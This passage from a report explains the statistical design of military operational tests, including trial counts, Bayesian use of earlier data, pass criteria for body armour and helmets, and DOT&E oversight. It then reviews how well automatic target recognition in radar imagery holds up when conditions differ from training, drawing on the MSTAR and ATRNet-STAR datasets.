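1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²

The scaled prediction variance equals 1 in the middle of the envelope and 4 at its corners, so the margin of error is twice as wide when all three conditions are extreme. Planners can compare designs by the share of the envelope where this variance stays below some limit. In Gilmore's example, one design keeps it below 4 in nearly 80% of the envelope and another in only about 55%.

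The number of runs needed also depends on the order of the model planners intend to fit. A first-order model contains only main effects. A second-order model adds two-factor interactions and curvature, such as a detection range that peaks at medium altitude. Testers need at least three levels of a factor to detect curvature.

The F-35 fighter's air-to-ground test shows how the choice of statistical model can determine the number of trials. Lillard and Freeman describe 128 possible combinations of conditions and an approved plan for 16 trials. The test team listed the interactions it expected to matter and found it needed at least 21 trials to estimate them. The five extra trials also let the team compare the aircraft's variants and its two main weapons, but only if analysts combined all the data in one model.

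### The cost of pass-or-fail scores

Suppose testers want to know whether a sensor's success rate falls from 80% in clear weather to 70% in snow. They want 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting differences in either direction. For a pass-or-fail score, the number of trials in each condition is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 294

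The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.75 is the average of the two success rates.

Now suppose that success means detecting the target beyond a required range, and that detection ranges follow a normal distribution. If 80% of detections are beyond the required range, the mean is 0.842 standard deviations above it. If 70% are, the mean is 0.524 above it. Testers who record the range itself can look for this shift of 0.317 standard deviations directly:

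n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.317² ≈ 156

Recording the range therefore nearly halves the number of trials. According to the Navy handbook, pass-or-fail measures can take 5 to 10 times as many resources as continuous ones, but this is true mainly of systems that rarely fail. Detecting a fall from 99% to 97% takes about 770 pass-or-fail trials per condition but only about 80 continuous measurements, because most pass-or-fail trials are successes that don't show how close the system came to failing. The saving depends on the measurements being normally distributed, though. If snow leaves most detections unchanged but occasionally blinds the sensor, a calculation that assumes snow shifts every measurement equally will give the wrong number of trials.

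Army testers made this kind of saving with the Joint Chemical Agent Detector, according to Warner. They first scored whether the device detected an agent and repeated each set of conditions 16 times, which produced more than 10,000 data points. Later they measured how long detection took, with six repetitions and fewer than 1,000 data points. Going from 16 repetitions to six would only have reduced 10,000 points to about 3,750, so the change of measure can't explain the whole reduction. The later designs must also have covered fewer sets of conditions.

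### Trials that resemble one another

The Army's operational test of the Longbow Apache helicopter in the 1990s had an explicit argument for its size. In mock battles, testers compared how often Longbow teams and teams with the older Apache hit the enemy. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement and accepted a 10% chance of declaring an improvement that didn't exist. Since they didn't know the older helicopter's hit rate, they assumed 50%, where pass-or-fail results vary most. The National Research Council panel gives their formula:

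n = 2 × [(1.28 + 1.28) / d]², where d = 2 arcsin √0.6 − 2 arcsin √0.5 ≈ 0.201

The two values of 1.28 correspond to the two 10% risks, and *d* is the improvement from 50% to 60% on a scale that makes the random variation roughly constant. The result is 325 engagements for each helicopter, roughly the number the Army ran. The panel considered this typical of the best practice at the time. It added that for the largest programmes, the budget usually couldn't cover the calculated number, and that negotiations produced a much smaller test.

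The 325 engagements were individual opportunities to fire, and each mock battle contained several. Engagements in the same battle share a crew, weather and an opponent, so their results probably resemble one another. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. If each battle had 10 engagements with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and 325 engagements would provide about as much information as 171 independent ones. Analysts who allowed for this would have about 72% power instead of 90%. Analysts who ignored it would have about an 18% chance, instead of 10%, of finding an improvement when there was none.

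Adding more battles to a test helps much more than adding engagements to the same battles. If the correlation between engagements in the same battle is 0.1, ten battles can never provide more information than 100 independent engagements, however long the battles last.

Testers group runs when a condition is hard to change. The Navy handbook describes a test with day and night runs. Alternating between them would allow only two runs a day, so the crew does three in the late afternoon, waits for dark and does three more. The handbook says the statistical power to detect an effect of time of day will probably be below 50%. But if the crew also switches between two sensor modes within each group, the comparison of modes is still precise because both modes are tested in the same afternoon or evening.

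### Stopping a test early

In a sequential test, the testers decide after each trial or batch whether they need more. A standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far. Under Truett's levels, a system with a 90% success rate should pass and one with an 80% rate should fail. A success is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 times as likely for the better system, and a failure is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 times as likely for the worse one. Starting from 1, the testers multiply by 1.125 for each success and divide by 2 for each failure. They stop when the total reaches 9 or falls to 1/9, which keeps both risks at about 10%.

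Nineteen successes in a row would end the test, as would four failures in a row at the start. The test would take roughly 50 trials on average if the true rate is 90% and somewhat fewer if it is 80%, compared with 86 for the fixed test. But an individual test can run longer than 86 trials, which is awkward when a unit has booked a test range for two weeks. The National Research Council panel found sequential tests uncommon in operational testing. It mentioned the scheduling of soldiers and facilities and the need to analyse results quickly as reasons, and suspected that the technical difficulty also discouraged testers.

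Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance. If they repeat a failed 22-trial test and accept a pass on the second attempt, a system with exactly 90% reliability passes about 19% of the time instead of 10%.

Lillard and Freeman describe a test of submarine sonar software that ended early after an interim analysis. Operators listened to recordings of real encounters on two versions of the software, and the testers measured how long they took to detect the other submarine. The plan had 110 runs and 89% power to detect a difference of one standard deviation between versions. Power for the other factors was over 99%, but the testers grouped the runs for each version by day, which reduced the power to compare versions. After the first round, analysts found that operators were significantly faster with the newer version and that the remaining runs would add little. The testers finished with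 100 runs, but only 23 used the older version, and none of those covered one combination of conditions. The difference between versions had a p-value of 0.0025, so the single early look at the data is unlikely to explain it. But for the combination with no runs on the older version, the comparison depends on the statistical model.

### Using earlier data

Engineers have usually tested a system for years before its operational test begins. Bayesian methods let testers use some of that evidence. Testers start with a prior distribution, which describes what they believe about the success rate before the test, and update it with each result to get a posterior distribution.

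Suppose the testers start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 90% is 1 − 0.9^(n+1). This probability passes 90% after 21 successes. If the system has already succeeded in all 15 of its developmental trials, and the testers give those trials full weight, they need only six more successes without a failure.

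A Bayesian test can be much shorter than a conventional one. In a reliability example from DOT&E, a conventional test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a 10% buyer's risk and a 58% developer's risk. The Bayesian test takes 2,940 miles, with risks of 10% and 5%. However, the buyer's risk in this kind of Bayesian test is normally the probability that a system falls short given that it passed, and that probability is only as reliable as the prior.

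The main objection is that developmental trials usually take place in easier conditions. *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation* (2023) describes developmental data as coming from a "related, but different" distribution. Suppose the system in the example almost always works for engineers but succeeds only 80% of the time with soldiers in the field. It would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 21 operational trials without a failure, but a 26% chance of getting through six. Systems that do well in development but poorly in the field would therefore get the shortest operational tests, even though operational testing is meant to catch them.

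DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* advises testers to weight earlier data by its relevance and to avoid priors so strong that operational results can hardly change them. If each developmental trial in the example counts as half a trial, the testers need 14 operational successes, and the 80% system's chance of passing falls to about 4%. The weight of one half is a guess, because the right weight depends on how much worse the system performs in operational conditions, and the testers need operational trials to find that out. DOT&E therefore also recommends checking how much the conclusion changes under different priors. This advice comes from the office's guidebook for test plans, which DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) has replaced.

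Medlin and colleagues reported in 2021 that combining developmental and operational data was still controversial and that testers decided case by case whether to do it. They count the B61 nuclear bomb as a successful example of combining the two. Its contractor worked with both groups of government testers throughout development, and the operational evaluation used the contractor's knowledge of the design as well as early test data. An evaluation based on operational data alone would have taken more time and testing. On many other programmes, testers can't combine the data because the development contract doesn't require the contractor to hand over its data.

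## How pass criteria are set and applied

After an operational test, different people answer three questions. Testers compare the results with the written requirement, such as a minimum detection range. The service test agency and, on major programmes, the director of DOT&E judge whether the system is effective and suitable. Acquisition officials then decide whether to buy it in quantity and give it to units. "It passed the test" could refer to any of these answers, which often conflict.

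### What the law requires before full production

Manufacturers usually start with low-rate initial production, which makes small batches that include the items for the test. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code forbids the Pentagon to take a major weapon programme beyond that stage before its initial operational test is complete. The director must approve the test plan in writing and decides how many items the Pentagon buys for testing. After the test, the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. Officials can't make the final decision on full production until the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress have this report. An assessment based only on simulation or documents does not count as an operational test.

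The law sets no pass mark and the director has no veto, so officials may approve full production of a system that the director has called ineffective. They may also send a system to units before deciding on full production. In that case, the director must report as soon as practicable after the decision to use it, so soldiers may have the equipment before Congress has the assessment.

In December 2025 Congress exempted some programmes from the requirement for a separate initial operational test. The exemption, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, covers any programme the Secretary designates, as well as new programmes for software and certain related hardware. It would probably include most new military AI software. For these programmes, the services combine developmental and operational testing under one strategy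 and give the director access to all the raw data. The director still evaluates the data independently but has no power to demand a particular test or approve the plans in advance.

### Why a requirement and a judgement can disagree

A written requirement often has two values. The threshold is the minimum the buyer will accept, and the objective is a better value the buyer would like. A radio might have a threshold range of 10 kilometres and an objective of 15. DOT&E (2017) told planners in its guidebook for test plans to list both values for each key requirement. It also asked for a short list of "critical operational issues", which are questions about the mission, such as whether a patrol using the radio can call for help in time.

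DOT&E's *DOTE FY2012* (2012) calls checking thresholds a "subsidiary purpose" of operational testing, because a system can meet its thresholds and still fail in combat. For example, a radio can reach the required 15 kilometres but be too slow to set up under fire.

The P-8A patrol aircraft is the office's main example. Gilmore wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2013) that the aircraft could meet every key threshold and still have significant shortfalls in its missions. The thresholds covered reliability, self-protection, radios, and the ability to carry weapons and sonobuoys (floating sonar devices) over a stated distance. None required the aircraft to find and sink a submarine, its primary mission. In the extreme case, Gilmore wrote, a contractor could meet them all with an aircraft that had no mission capability. Reviews during development usually track such thresholds, so a programme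 can appear successful for years before an operational test reveals the problem.

The Air Force has kept the KC-46 tanker, which refuels other aircraft in flight, in service even though the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that it was missing many of its suitability measures. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Mission Capable Rates Slipped Further from Goal in 2024*, the Air Force requires 90% of these aircraft to be mission capable, but the rate was 65% in 2023. Even that figure includes some aircraft that could fly but not refuel others, for example because of a broken boom. Keeping the tanker in service can be reasonable, because a fleet that falls short of its target can still refuel a lot of aircraft. DOT&E similarly judged most variants of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle effective despite their breakdowns.

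### Body armour as a strict pass-or-fail test

A strict threshold makes more sense for the ceramic plates in body armour. A manufacturer makes thousands of plates to one design, the buyer specifies the bullet and its speed, and a soldier may die if the bullet gets through. The user's skill also affects the result much less than it does with an aircraft or a radio. Since shooting a plate destroys it, the buyer has to judge the design from a sample.

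Until 2010 the Pentagon had no common standard for sampling body armor plates for testing. The DoD Inspector General found that the Army and the special operations command used different sample sizes, shot patterns and pass rules, even against the same bullets. The Army tested 27 plates, with one for each of nine environmental conditions, while special operations tested at least 146. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2009) examined whether the Army had followed its own test protocols in 2008, when it awarded contracts worth over $8 billion for designs that had passed.

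DOT&E's *Standardization of Hard Body Armor Testing* (2010) set a common minimum of 60 plates for each type of bullet, with two shots at each plate. Testers leave six plates untreated and drop another six to damage them. The other 48 go through eight treatments, six plates each, including heat, cold, salt water and jet fuel. The results must show with 90% confidence that the design stops at least 90% of bullets on the first shot and 70% on the second.

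Testers also mount the armour on clay and measure the dent each bullet leaves in the clay, because armour that stops a bullet can still be driven into the wearer's body. They must show with 90% confidence that at least 90% of first-shot dents, and 80% of second-shot dents, are no deeper than 44 millimetres.

The first-shot rule allows two penetrations in 60 plates. The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) acknowledged that this could look bad, and compared the rule with others. The table adds figures, calculated in the same way, for a 60-plate test that allows no penetrations.

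| Plates tested | Penetrations allowed | Chance that a design stopping 90% of bullets passes | Chance that a design stopping 98% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 9.8% | 36% |
| 40 | 1 | 8.0% | 19% |
| 60 | 2 | 5.3% | 12% |
| 60 | 0 | 0.2% | 70% |

The 22-plate test is more likely than the 60-plate standard to accept the worse design and to reject the better one, even though it allows no penetrations. It would also leave only about two plates for each condition. Allowing no penetrations in 60 plates would protect the buyer well, but a manufacturer whose design stops 98% of bullets would usually fail.

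The council's committee supported the new standard but worried that manufacturers might make plates thicker to reduce their risk of failing. Soldiers may tire more quickly in heavier armour or stop wearing it. The scoring rules also encourage thicker plates. If a bullet travels too slowly, testers count the shot as a failure when the bullet gets through but ignore it when the plate stops the bullet with an acceptable dent. The clay adds random variation that testers can't separate from variation in the plates. Although the test is well defined, its limit on dent depth had no firm medical basis, and the committee wanted research on how depth relates to injury.

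The standard also counts penetrations from all conditions together. Suppose a design stops every first shot except in the cold, where a third of the bullets get through. With six cold plates in the test, the design has a 68% chance of staying within the limit of two penetrations. During the committee's briefings, participants discussed a rule that would also fail any design with a penetration in an untreated plate or with two in the same condition. This rule would reduce the design's chance of passing to 35%.

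The committee noted that this was an acceptance test, which checks a product against its contract. An operational test might use more untreated plates if soldiers mostly fight in ordinary conditions. Passing the first test also doesn't guarantee the quality of later production lots, so DOT&E proposed testing samples from each lot, such as 32 plates from a lot of 1,201 to 3,200.

### When the threshold is too easy

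DOT&E applied the same 90% standard to helmets, with worse results. The Army had allowed no penetrations in 20 shots at four large helmets. DOT&E's replacement test used 240 shots at 48 helmets in four sizes and allowed up to 17 penetrations. The larger test gave much better information about sizes and conditions. But the National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) reported that bullets penetrated existing helmets in about 0.5% of shots or fewer. A helmet penetrated ten times as often, in 5% of shots, would have had a 95% chance of passing the new test, compared with a little over one in three under the old one.

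The committee found no scientific basis for accepting a penetration rate as high as 10% and feared that manufacturers would let quality decline. It recommended that the test at least ensure that new helmets resist bullets as well as current ones, unless research linked penetration rates to injuries.

The Army had already changed the test in 2012, with DOT&E's approval. A design must now survive 22 shots without a penetration before testers fire the other 218, of which up to 17 may penetrate. A helmet with a 5% penetration rate has only a 32% chance of passing the first stage. The committee observed that this change largely separates the decision to buy from the description of performance. Most rejections of bad designs come from the first 22 shots, and testers use all 240 to measure how the helmet performs by size and condition.

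### Reports that list limitations

For most systems, Gilmore wanted testers to characterise performance, meaning to report it for each condition. In the earlier detection-range example, a characterisation report would give the range and its margin of error in each of the eight conditions, not just the passing average, and would list the conditions left untested.

A report can therefore list two kinds of limitation: weaknesses in the system and gaps in the test. A commander can restrict how the unit uses a system with a known weakness until engineers fix it. If a condition wasn't tested, nobody knows whether a restriction is necessary, so the cautious choice is to avoid that condition until someone tests it. The Army did something similar with the C-17 when it withheld approval for mass parachute drops in close formation.

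The Navy's self-defence tests show how closing a gap in testing can lead to fixes. Firing missiles at a ship from close range would endanger its crew, so the Navy uses an unmanned, remotely controlled ship with real radars and weapons. Gilmore wrote in 2013 that without this ship, testers would have missed critical problems in the defences of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. Simulations had not reproduced many of the test results. By then the Navy had corrected many of the problems, and Gilmore wanted the same kind of test for its next destroyers.

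A fix usually requires a follow-on test, because the director's original opinion covers only the items tested. The services also release some systems in stages. According to the National Academies, the Air Force declares "initial operating capability" when a regular unit can use a system effectively, and "full operational capability" only when the system can carry out all its intended missions in its various environments. The second declaration may come after several more years of development and testing.

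### Whether judgement leaves too much room for pressure

A programme manager can dispute a report with eight results and a list of limitations more easily than a single pass mark, for example by urging testers to treat a bad condition as rare or to describe a serious failure as a limitation. If a threshold is set in advance, an outsider can check whether the system met it. The testing office may also be under more pressure since its civilian posts were cut, and in DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) the director lists support for the Pentagon's strategy to speed up acquisition among the office's aims. This doesn't show that the office has softened any judgement, but it makes it reasonable to worry that it could.

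A threshold is open to pressure too, because people choose it and, as Asman complained in 1983, can lower it after poor results. DOT&E's draft body armour standard required plates to stop 80% of second shots, but the office reduced this to 70% after discussions with the buyers, the Army and special operations. The reduction may have been sensible. The council's committee praised the discussions because it didn't want a new statistical rule to eliminate armour that had worked well in combat. It knew of no deaths caused by a plate failing to stop a bullet it was designed to stop, although the armour was not always returned with the casualty.

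A single threshold also fails when nobody has applied pressure. Testers could follow the 60-plate rule exactly and approve armour that fails in the cold, or do the same with the 240-shot rule and approve helmets ten times worse than the old ones. A buyer told only that the product passed would not see either mistake. Results for each condition at least give the buyer a chance to notice the problem, even if the testers' overall judgement is too generous.

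Testers can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum in advance for the few conditions where failure would be unacceptable and reporting performance in all the others. Testing against each minimum takes many trials, so most programmes can set only a few. For the other conditions, the main protection is that an independent director approves the test plan before anyone sees the results, then sends the same report to the Secretary and Congress. The Secretary can add comments but can't edit the report. For programmes under the 2025 exemption, the director can't require advance approval of the plan, and Congress receives a summary in the office's annual report.

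## Automatic target recognition when conditions depart from training

Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data. In the 1990s, researchers began listing the conditions that might cause their software to fail, and they have since tested many of those conditions. Their results show how much accuracy a recognition system can lose when conditions differ from those in its training. Most of the public evidence is about vehicles in radar images.

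### From radar image to vehicle type

The usual sensor is a synthetic aperture radar. An aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The radar provides its own illumination, so it works at night and in bad weather. Each pixel records how strongly a patch of ground reflects the pulses. A tank appears as a cluster of bright spots with a dark radar shadow behind it.

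*Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) describes the three stages of a typical system. First, a fast detector scans the whole image and discards only obvious clutter. Clutter is anything that is not a target, such as trees and buildings. A discriminator then examines the remaining spots more closely and removes more clutter. Finally, a classifier names the type of vehicle in each spot that is left or rejects the spot as of no interest.

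A vehicle that the detector misses never reaches the classifier. If each of the three stages handled 95% of vehicles correctly, the whole system would correctly name only about 86% of them. Many published accuracy figures come from images that researchers have already cropped around a vehicle, so they cover only the last stage.

Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, describe a classifier that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The laboratory stored 72 templates for each vehicle type, one for every 5 degrees of rotation. The classifier compares a new image with each template:

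mean squared error = (1/N) × Σ (image pixel − template pixel)²

Here *N* is the number of pixels. The classifier picks the type with the lowest error, or returns "unknown" if even the best match is poor. Image analysts then make the final identification from the picture and the best-matching templates. The laboratory expected two analysts and a supervisor to produce a report within five minutes, a job that had taken seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty minutes. An operational test of this system would have to score the analysts' reports, because the analysts could correct the classifier's mistakes or be misled by them.

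### Why the same vehicle can look different

Radar images of a single vehicle vary a great deal. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, gives two main reasons. First, the vehicle's outline changes as the vehicle turns relative to the radar, as it would in a photograph. Second, echoes from neighbouring surfaces interfere with one another and produce a pattern of bright and dark grains called speckle. Changing the radar's angle by a few degrees barely alters the outline but can completely rearrange the speckle.

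Crews also turn turrets, open hatches, and attach fuel drums, toolboxes and towing cables. If a tank has ten such features, each with two possible states, it has 2^10 = 1,024 configurations. With 72 templates for each, the classifier would need 73,728 templates for one type of tank, all for a radar looking down at one angle. An enemy may also hide the tank under netting designed to scatter radar. Dudgeon considered the range of possible backgrounds even larger and harder to model.

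### MSTAR and its operating conditions

In the 1990s, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. Its engineers hoped to avoid storing a template for every situation. Their software would generate a hypothesis about what an image showed, such as a T-72 tank facing north with its turret turned, use a three-dimensional model to predict the radar image, and compare the prediction with the actual image.

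The programme planned to test this approach under "extended operating conditions" meant to resemble a battlefield. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, list them:

- different viewing angles, including the depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down)
- articulation, such as a turned turret
- different configurations, such as added equipment
- obscuration, when something hides part of the vehicle or a tall object's echo falls on top of it
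- differences between individual vehicles of the same type

In the language of test design, these are factors, and the programme named them before it had the results.

The programme released some of its images to the public, and they became the field's standard benchmark. Under the benchmark's "standard operating conditions", researchers train on images with a depression angle of 17° and test on images at 15°. A common version has ten vehicle types, with 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images, according to a survey by Kechagias-Stamatis (2020). The training and test images show the same ten individual vehicles.

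A sample of 2,425 images therefore provides little information about other vehicles of the same types. There are about 242 images of each vehicle. If results for the same vehicle had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect would be about 25, so the whole set would provide about as much information as 96 independent images. As with the mock battles in the Apache test, adding vehicles would help much more than adding images of the same ones.

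The public data cover the extended conditions unevenly. For larger changes of angle, researchers normally test at 30° and 45°, but the commonly used images at those angles show only three of the ten types: a howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun. Random guessing would be right a third of the time with three types but only a tenth of the time with ten, so scores from the two tests aren't comparable. For concealment and noise, researchers usually edit the images, for example by blanking out 10% to 50% of the target.

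Kechagias-Stamatis counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones. Two papers can therefore report results under extended conditions without having run the same test. Developers also know the test images in advance and can keep adjusting a method until it does well on them. An independent test dataset, which the developer never sees, would prevent this. Ross and Mossing (1999), evaluators in the MSTAR programme, listed independence in evaluation among the subjects that people in the programme had come to understand better.

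### Changing the vehicle and the image quality together

Novak and colleagues tested their template classifier with MSTAR images of 18 vehicles, taken from an aircraft in Alabama in 1995. They made templates from ten vehicles and tested on the other eight. Six of the eight were different examples of types that had templates. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were types without templates, so the correct answer was "unknown". They repeated the test at three image resolutions. The percentages in the overall row are the paper's, and the others are calculated from its counts.

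| Test vehicle | Correct at 0.3 m | Correct at 0.5 m | Correct at 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 without side skirts | 98% | 96% | 51% |
| T-72 with fuel drums | 85% | 85% | 37% |
| M35 truck (should be "unknown") | 98% | 95% | 69% |
| Humvee (should be "unknown") | 77% | 25% | 9% |
| All eight vehicles | 93.9% | 84.1% | 45.4% |

The effect of blurring depended on the vehicle. Coarsening the resolution from 0.3 to 0.5 metres hardly affected the classifier's ability to reject the M35, but its rejection rate for the Humvee fell from 77% to 25%. If the researchers had tested only the M35, they would have concluded that half-metre images were good enough for rejecting unfamiliar trucks.

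The results for the two T-72s suggest that fuel drums lowered performance by about 14 percentage points at the finest resolution, since the missing skirts made almost no difference. But the T-72 with drums was also a different tank, so its other peculiarities may have contributed. Separating these effects would have required images of the same tank with and without its drums.

The kind of mistake changed too. At 0.3 metres, the classifier got 39 of the 255 images of the tank with drums wrong and labelled all 39 "unknown". At 1.0 metre, it got 161 wrong and labelled 123 of them as some other vehicle. An analyst has a reason to look again at an image labelled "unknown", but may not have one when the label is the name of an American vehicle.

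The laboratory recovered part of the loss by sharpening the images before classifying them. This raised overall accuracy at 1.0 metre resolution from 45.4% to 73.4%. At 0.3 metres, accuracy rose only from 93.9% to 96.4%, but the classifier correctly rejected 223 of 244 Humvee images, up from 187.

Later experiments also varied the extended conditions. A 2014 review, *A Compact Methodology to Understand, Evaluate, and Predict the Performance*, reports that recognition rates were very sensitive to these conditions. It also criticizes most methods of evaluating target recognition for still ignoring a system's operating conditions.

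### Accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility

MSTAR's evaluators needed terms for these different results. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, proposed four concepts of performance: accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility. They wanted evaluators to consider explicitly how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions modeled by the software. The 2014 review describes four overlapping sets of conditions behind these ideas: those in training, those modeled by the software, those in the test and those in operation.

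Suppose developers have images of a T-72 with its turret facing forward, and their software can also predict what the tank looks like with the turret turned. The four concepts then fit naturally as follows:

- Accuracy is performance on new images with the turret forward, as in training.
- Extensibility is performance with the turret turned, which the software models but the training images don't show.
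- Robustness is performance under a camouflage net, which the software doesn't model at all.
- Utility is performance across the mix of conditions that users actually meet.

The standard MSTAR test, which changes the angle by two degrees, mostly measures accuracy in this sense. A buyer cares more about utility, which also depends on how common each condition is, as does the overall accuracy of the classifier in snow.

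The distinction between extensibility and robustness is clear for software built around explicit models, because its developers can list what it models. It is harder to apply to a neural network, which learns its own rules from examples. Its developers know which conditions were in the training images, but they have to test the network to find out which other conditions it can handle.

### Near-perfect scores and patches of grass

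*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural networks now classify nearly 99% of MSTAR images correctly under standard conditions. That is about 24 mistakes on 2,425 test images. But networks can classify some of the images correctly by using the ground around the vehicle.

The public images of each vehicle show the same clutter in training and testing, so a network can learn to identify a vehicle from the patch of grass around it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews the evidence. Schumacher and co-workers showed that several recognition methods reached high scores by using the identical clutter, and warned against applying MSTAR results to real conditions. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the vehicle type more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten types.

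That experiment shows that the background contains the information, but a network that can also see the vehicle might ignore the background. Other researchers therefore kept the vehicle and swapped the background in the test images, and accuracy fell to 50–60%. Some of that loss may come from the editing, because pasting a vehicle onto new ground can leave unnatural edges or brightness. Still, a network that recognised only the vehicle should not lose almost half its accuracy when the background changes.

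A third approach measures how much each part of an image contributes to the network's answer. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) does this for the vehicle and its background using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It finds that networks overfit to the background by different amounts. MSTAR scores don't normally reveal this because the background is as informative in the test images as in the training images. The standard score therefore can't distinguish a network that recognises the vehicle from one that relies partly on the background.

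*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes two main remedies that researchers have tried. Some cut the vehicle out before classifying it, and others alter the training images so that the background is no longer a useful clue. According to the paper, altering the images relies on knowing the target's size, which is hard to guarantee for an enemy target. Cutting out the vehicle can leave some ground around the edges. Kechagias-Stamatis found that the size of the cut-out patch varies from paper to paper, which makes scores difficult to compare.

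According to the 2026 review, all of these background studies used MSTAR, and most trained fairly small networks only once. They therefore don't establish how much a larger network, or one trained on more varied scenes, would depend on the background.

### Training on simulated images

Collecting radar images of foreign military vehicles is expensive and sometimes impossible, so developers would like to train on simulated images. In 1997, Ross and colleagues listed "synthetic trainability" among the concepts for judging a system's costs. A developer who trains a network only on simulated images and then uses it on measured ones deliberately creates an environmental shift.

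The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset for studying this shift. It pairs measured MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with simulated versions. Each simulated image is meant to match its measured one, so researchers can attribute more of the difference in a network's answers to the simulation rather than to a change of vehicle or angle. Liu and colleagues write that simulated images still differ from measured ones in their background clutter, their speckle and the way the vehicle scatters the radar signal. A network can learn details that exist only in the simulated images, just as it can learn the grass in MSTAR.

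Simulation can also make a test unrealistic. Blanking out part of an MSTAR image to imitate concealment only removes information. A real tree can block part of the vehicle's echo and add its own, so the image can have misleading bright spots as well as missing ones. Liu and colleagues found that blanked-out images do not look like the real obscured vehicles in their data. A good score on the edited images is therefore weak evidence that the network can recognise vehicles in a wood.

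### How much accuracy falls in ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. It has 194,324 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, taken by a drone at depression angles of 15° to 60°. The project took nearly two years. Eight people spent six months collecting the images, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months annotating them.

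The researchers tested ten classifiers under familiar conditions and then under five separate shifts. HDANet and SARATR-X are radar-image methods from the same laboratory, while ConvNeXt and ViT are general image-recognition networks. The table gives the accuracy of these four, and the highest figure in each row is also the highest among all ten classifiers.

| Test condition | HDANet | ConvNeXt | ViT | SARATR-X |
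|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 89.1% | 96.0% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| New radar frequency band | 79.5% | 88.4% | 65.7% | 89.2% |
| New polarisation | 63.1% | 83.1% | 53.6% | 84.6% |
| New depression angles | 32.9% | 43.1% | 30.4% | 39.9% |
| New scenes | 33.6% | 16.5% | 12.9% | 19.5% |
| New directions around the vehicle | 16.4% | 21.1% | 29.0% | 26.4% |

Polarisation is the orientation of the radio waves. For that test, the researchers trained on images with one combination of sent and received orientations and tested on the others.

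Part of each drop comes from having less training data. The networks had 68,091 training images for the familiar conditions but only 18,636 to 27,711 for the tests under changed conditions. The polarisation and depression angle tests can be compared more fairly, because each had 24,361 training images and 73,014 test images. The best network scored 84.6% with a new polarisation and 43.1% at new depression angles, a difference that the amount of training data can't explain.

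Scores under familiar conditions were a poor guide to which method would do best elsewhere. ViT scored lowest of the ten methods under familiar conditions but highest when the radar viewed vehicles from new directions. SARATR-X scored highest under familiar conditions, but HDANet beat it by 14 points in new scenes. A buyer who chose SARATR-X for its score under familiar conditions would have had the wrong classifier for a wood, where it scored 2.7%, close to the 2.5% expected from picking one of the 40 vehicle types at random.

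Results also varied within each shift. Training used images taken at 15°, and testing used steeper angles. ConvNeXt scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°, so its average of 43.1% is close to its score only at 45°. Gilmore's objection to averages applies here, because a user whose images are mostly taken at 60° should expect about half the published figure.

Accuracy sometimes rose again farther from the training conditions. For the test of new directions, the networks learned from images covering 0° to 60° around the vehicle. ResNet34, an older network, scored 8.5% from 120° to 180° but 17.4% from 180° to 240°, directly opposite the training images. A boxy vehicle probably has a similar outline from opposite sides. The 2014 review describes extended conditions as lying "away" from training, and for a classifier that distance can't be measured in degrees alone.

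Newer methods have narrowed some gaps much more than others. SARATR-X, which first learned general features from about 180,000 radar images, handled new frequency bands and polarisations well. In new scenes, HDANet nearly doubled ResNet34's score, from 18.0% to 33.6%, but still misidentified about two vehicles in three. HDANet learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings as well as to identify it, so its improvement fits the earlier evidence that networks depend on the background. Liu and colleagues wrote that they had found no good method for changes of scene or angle.

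In November 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* examined background shortcuts and gaps in viewing angle on both datasets. It also tested general models trained to connect images with text, without retraining them for the task. In early tests on MSTAR, these did much worse than networks trained on radar images of the vehicles.

### Reports from military users

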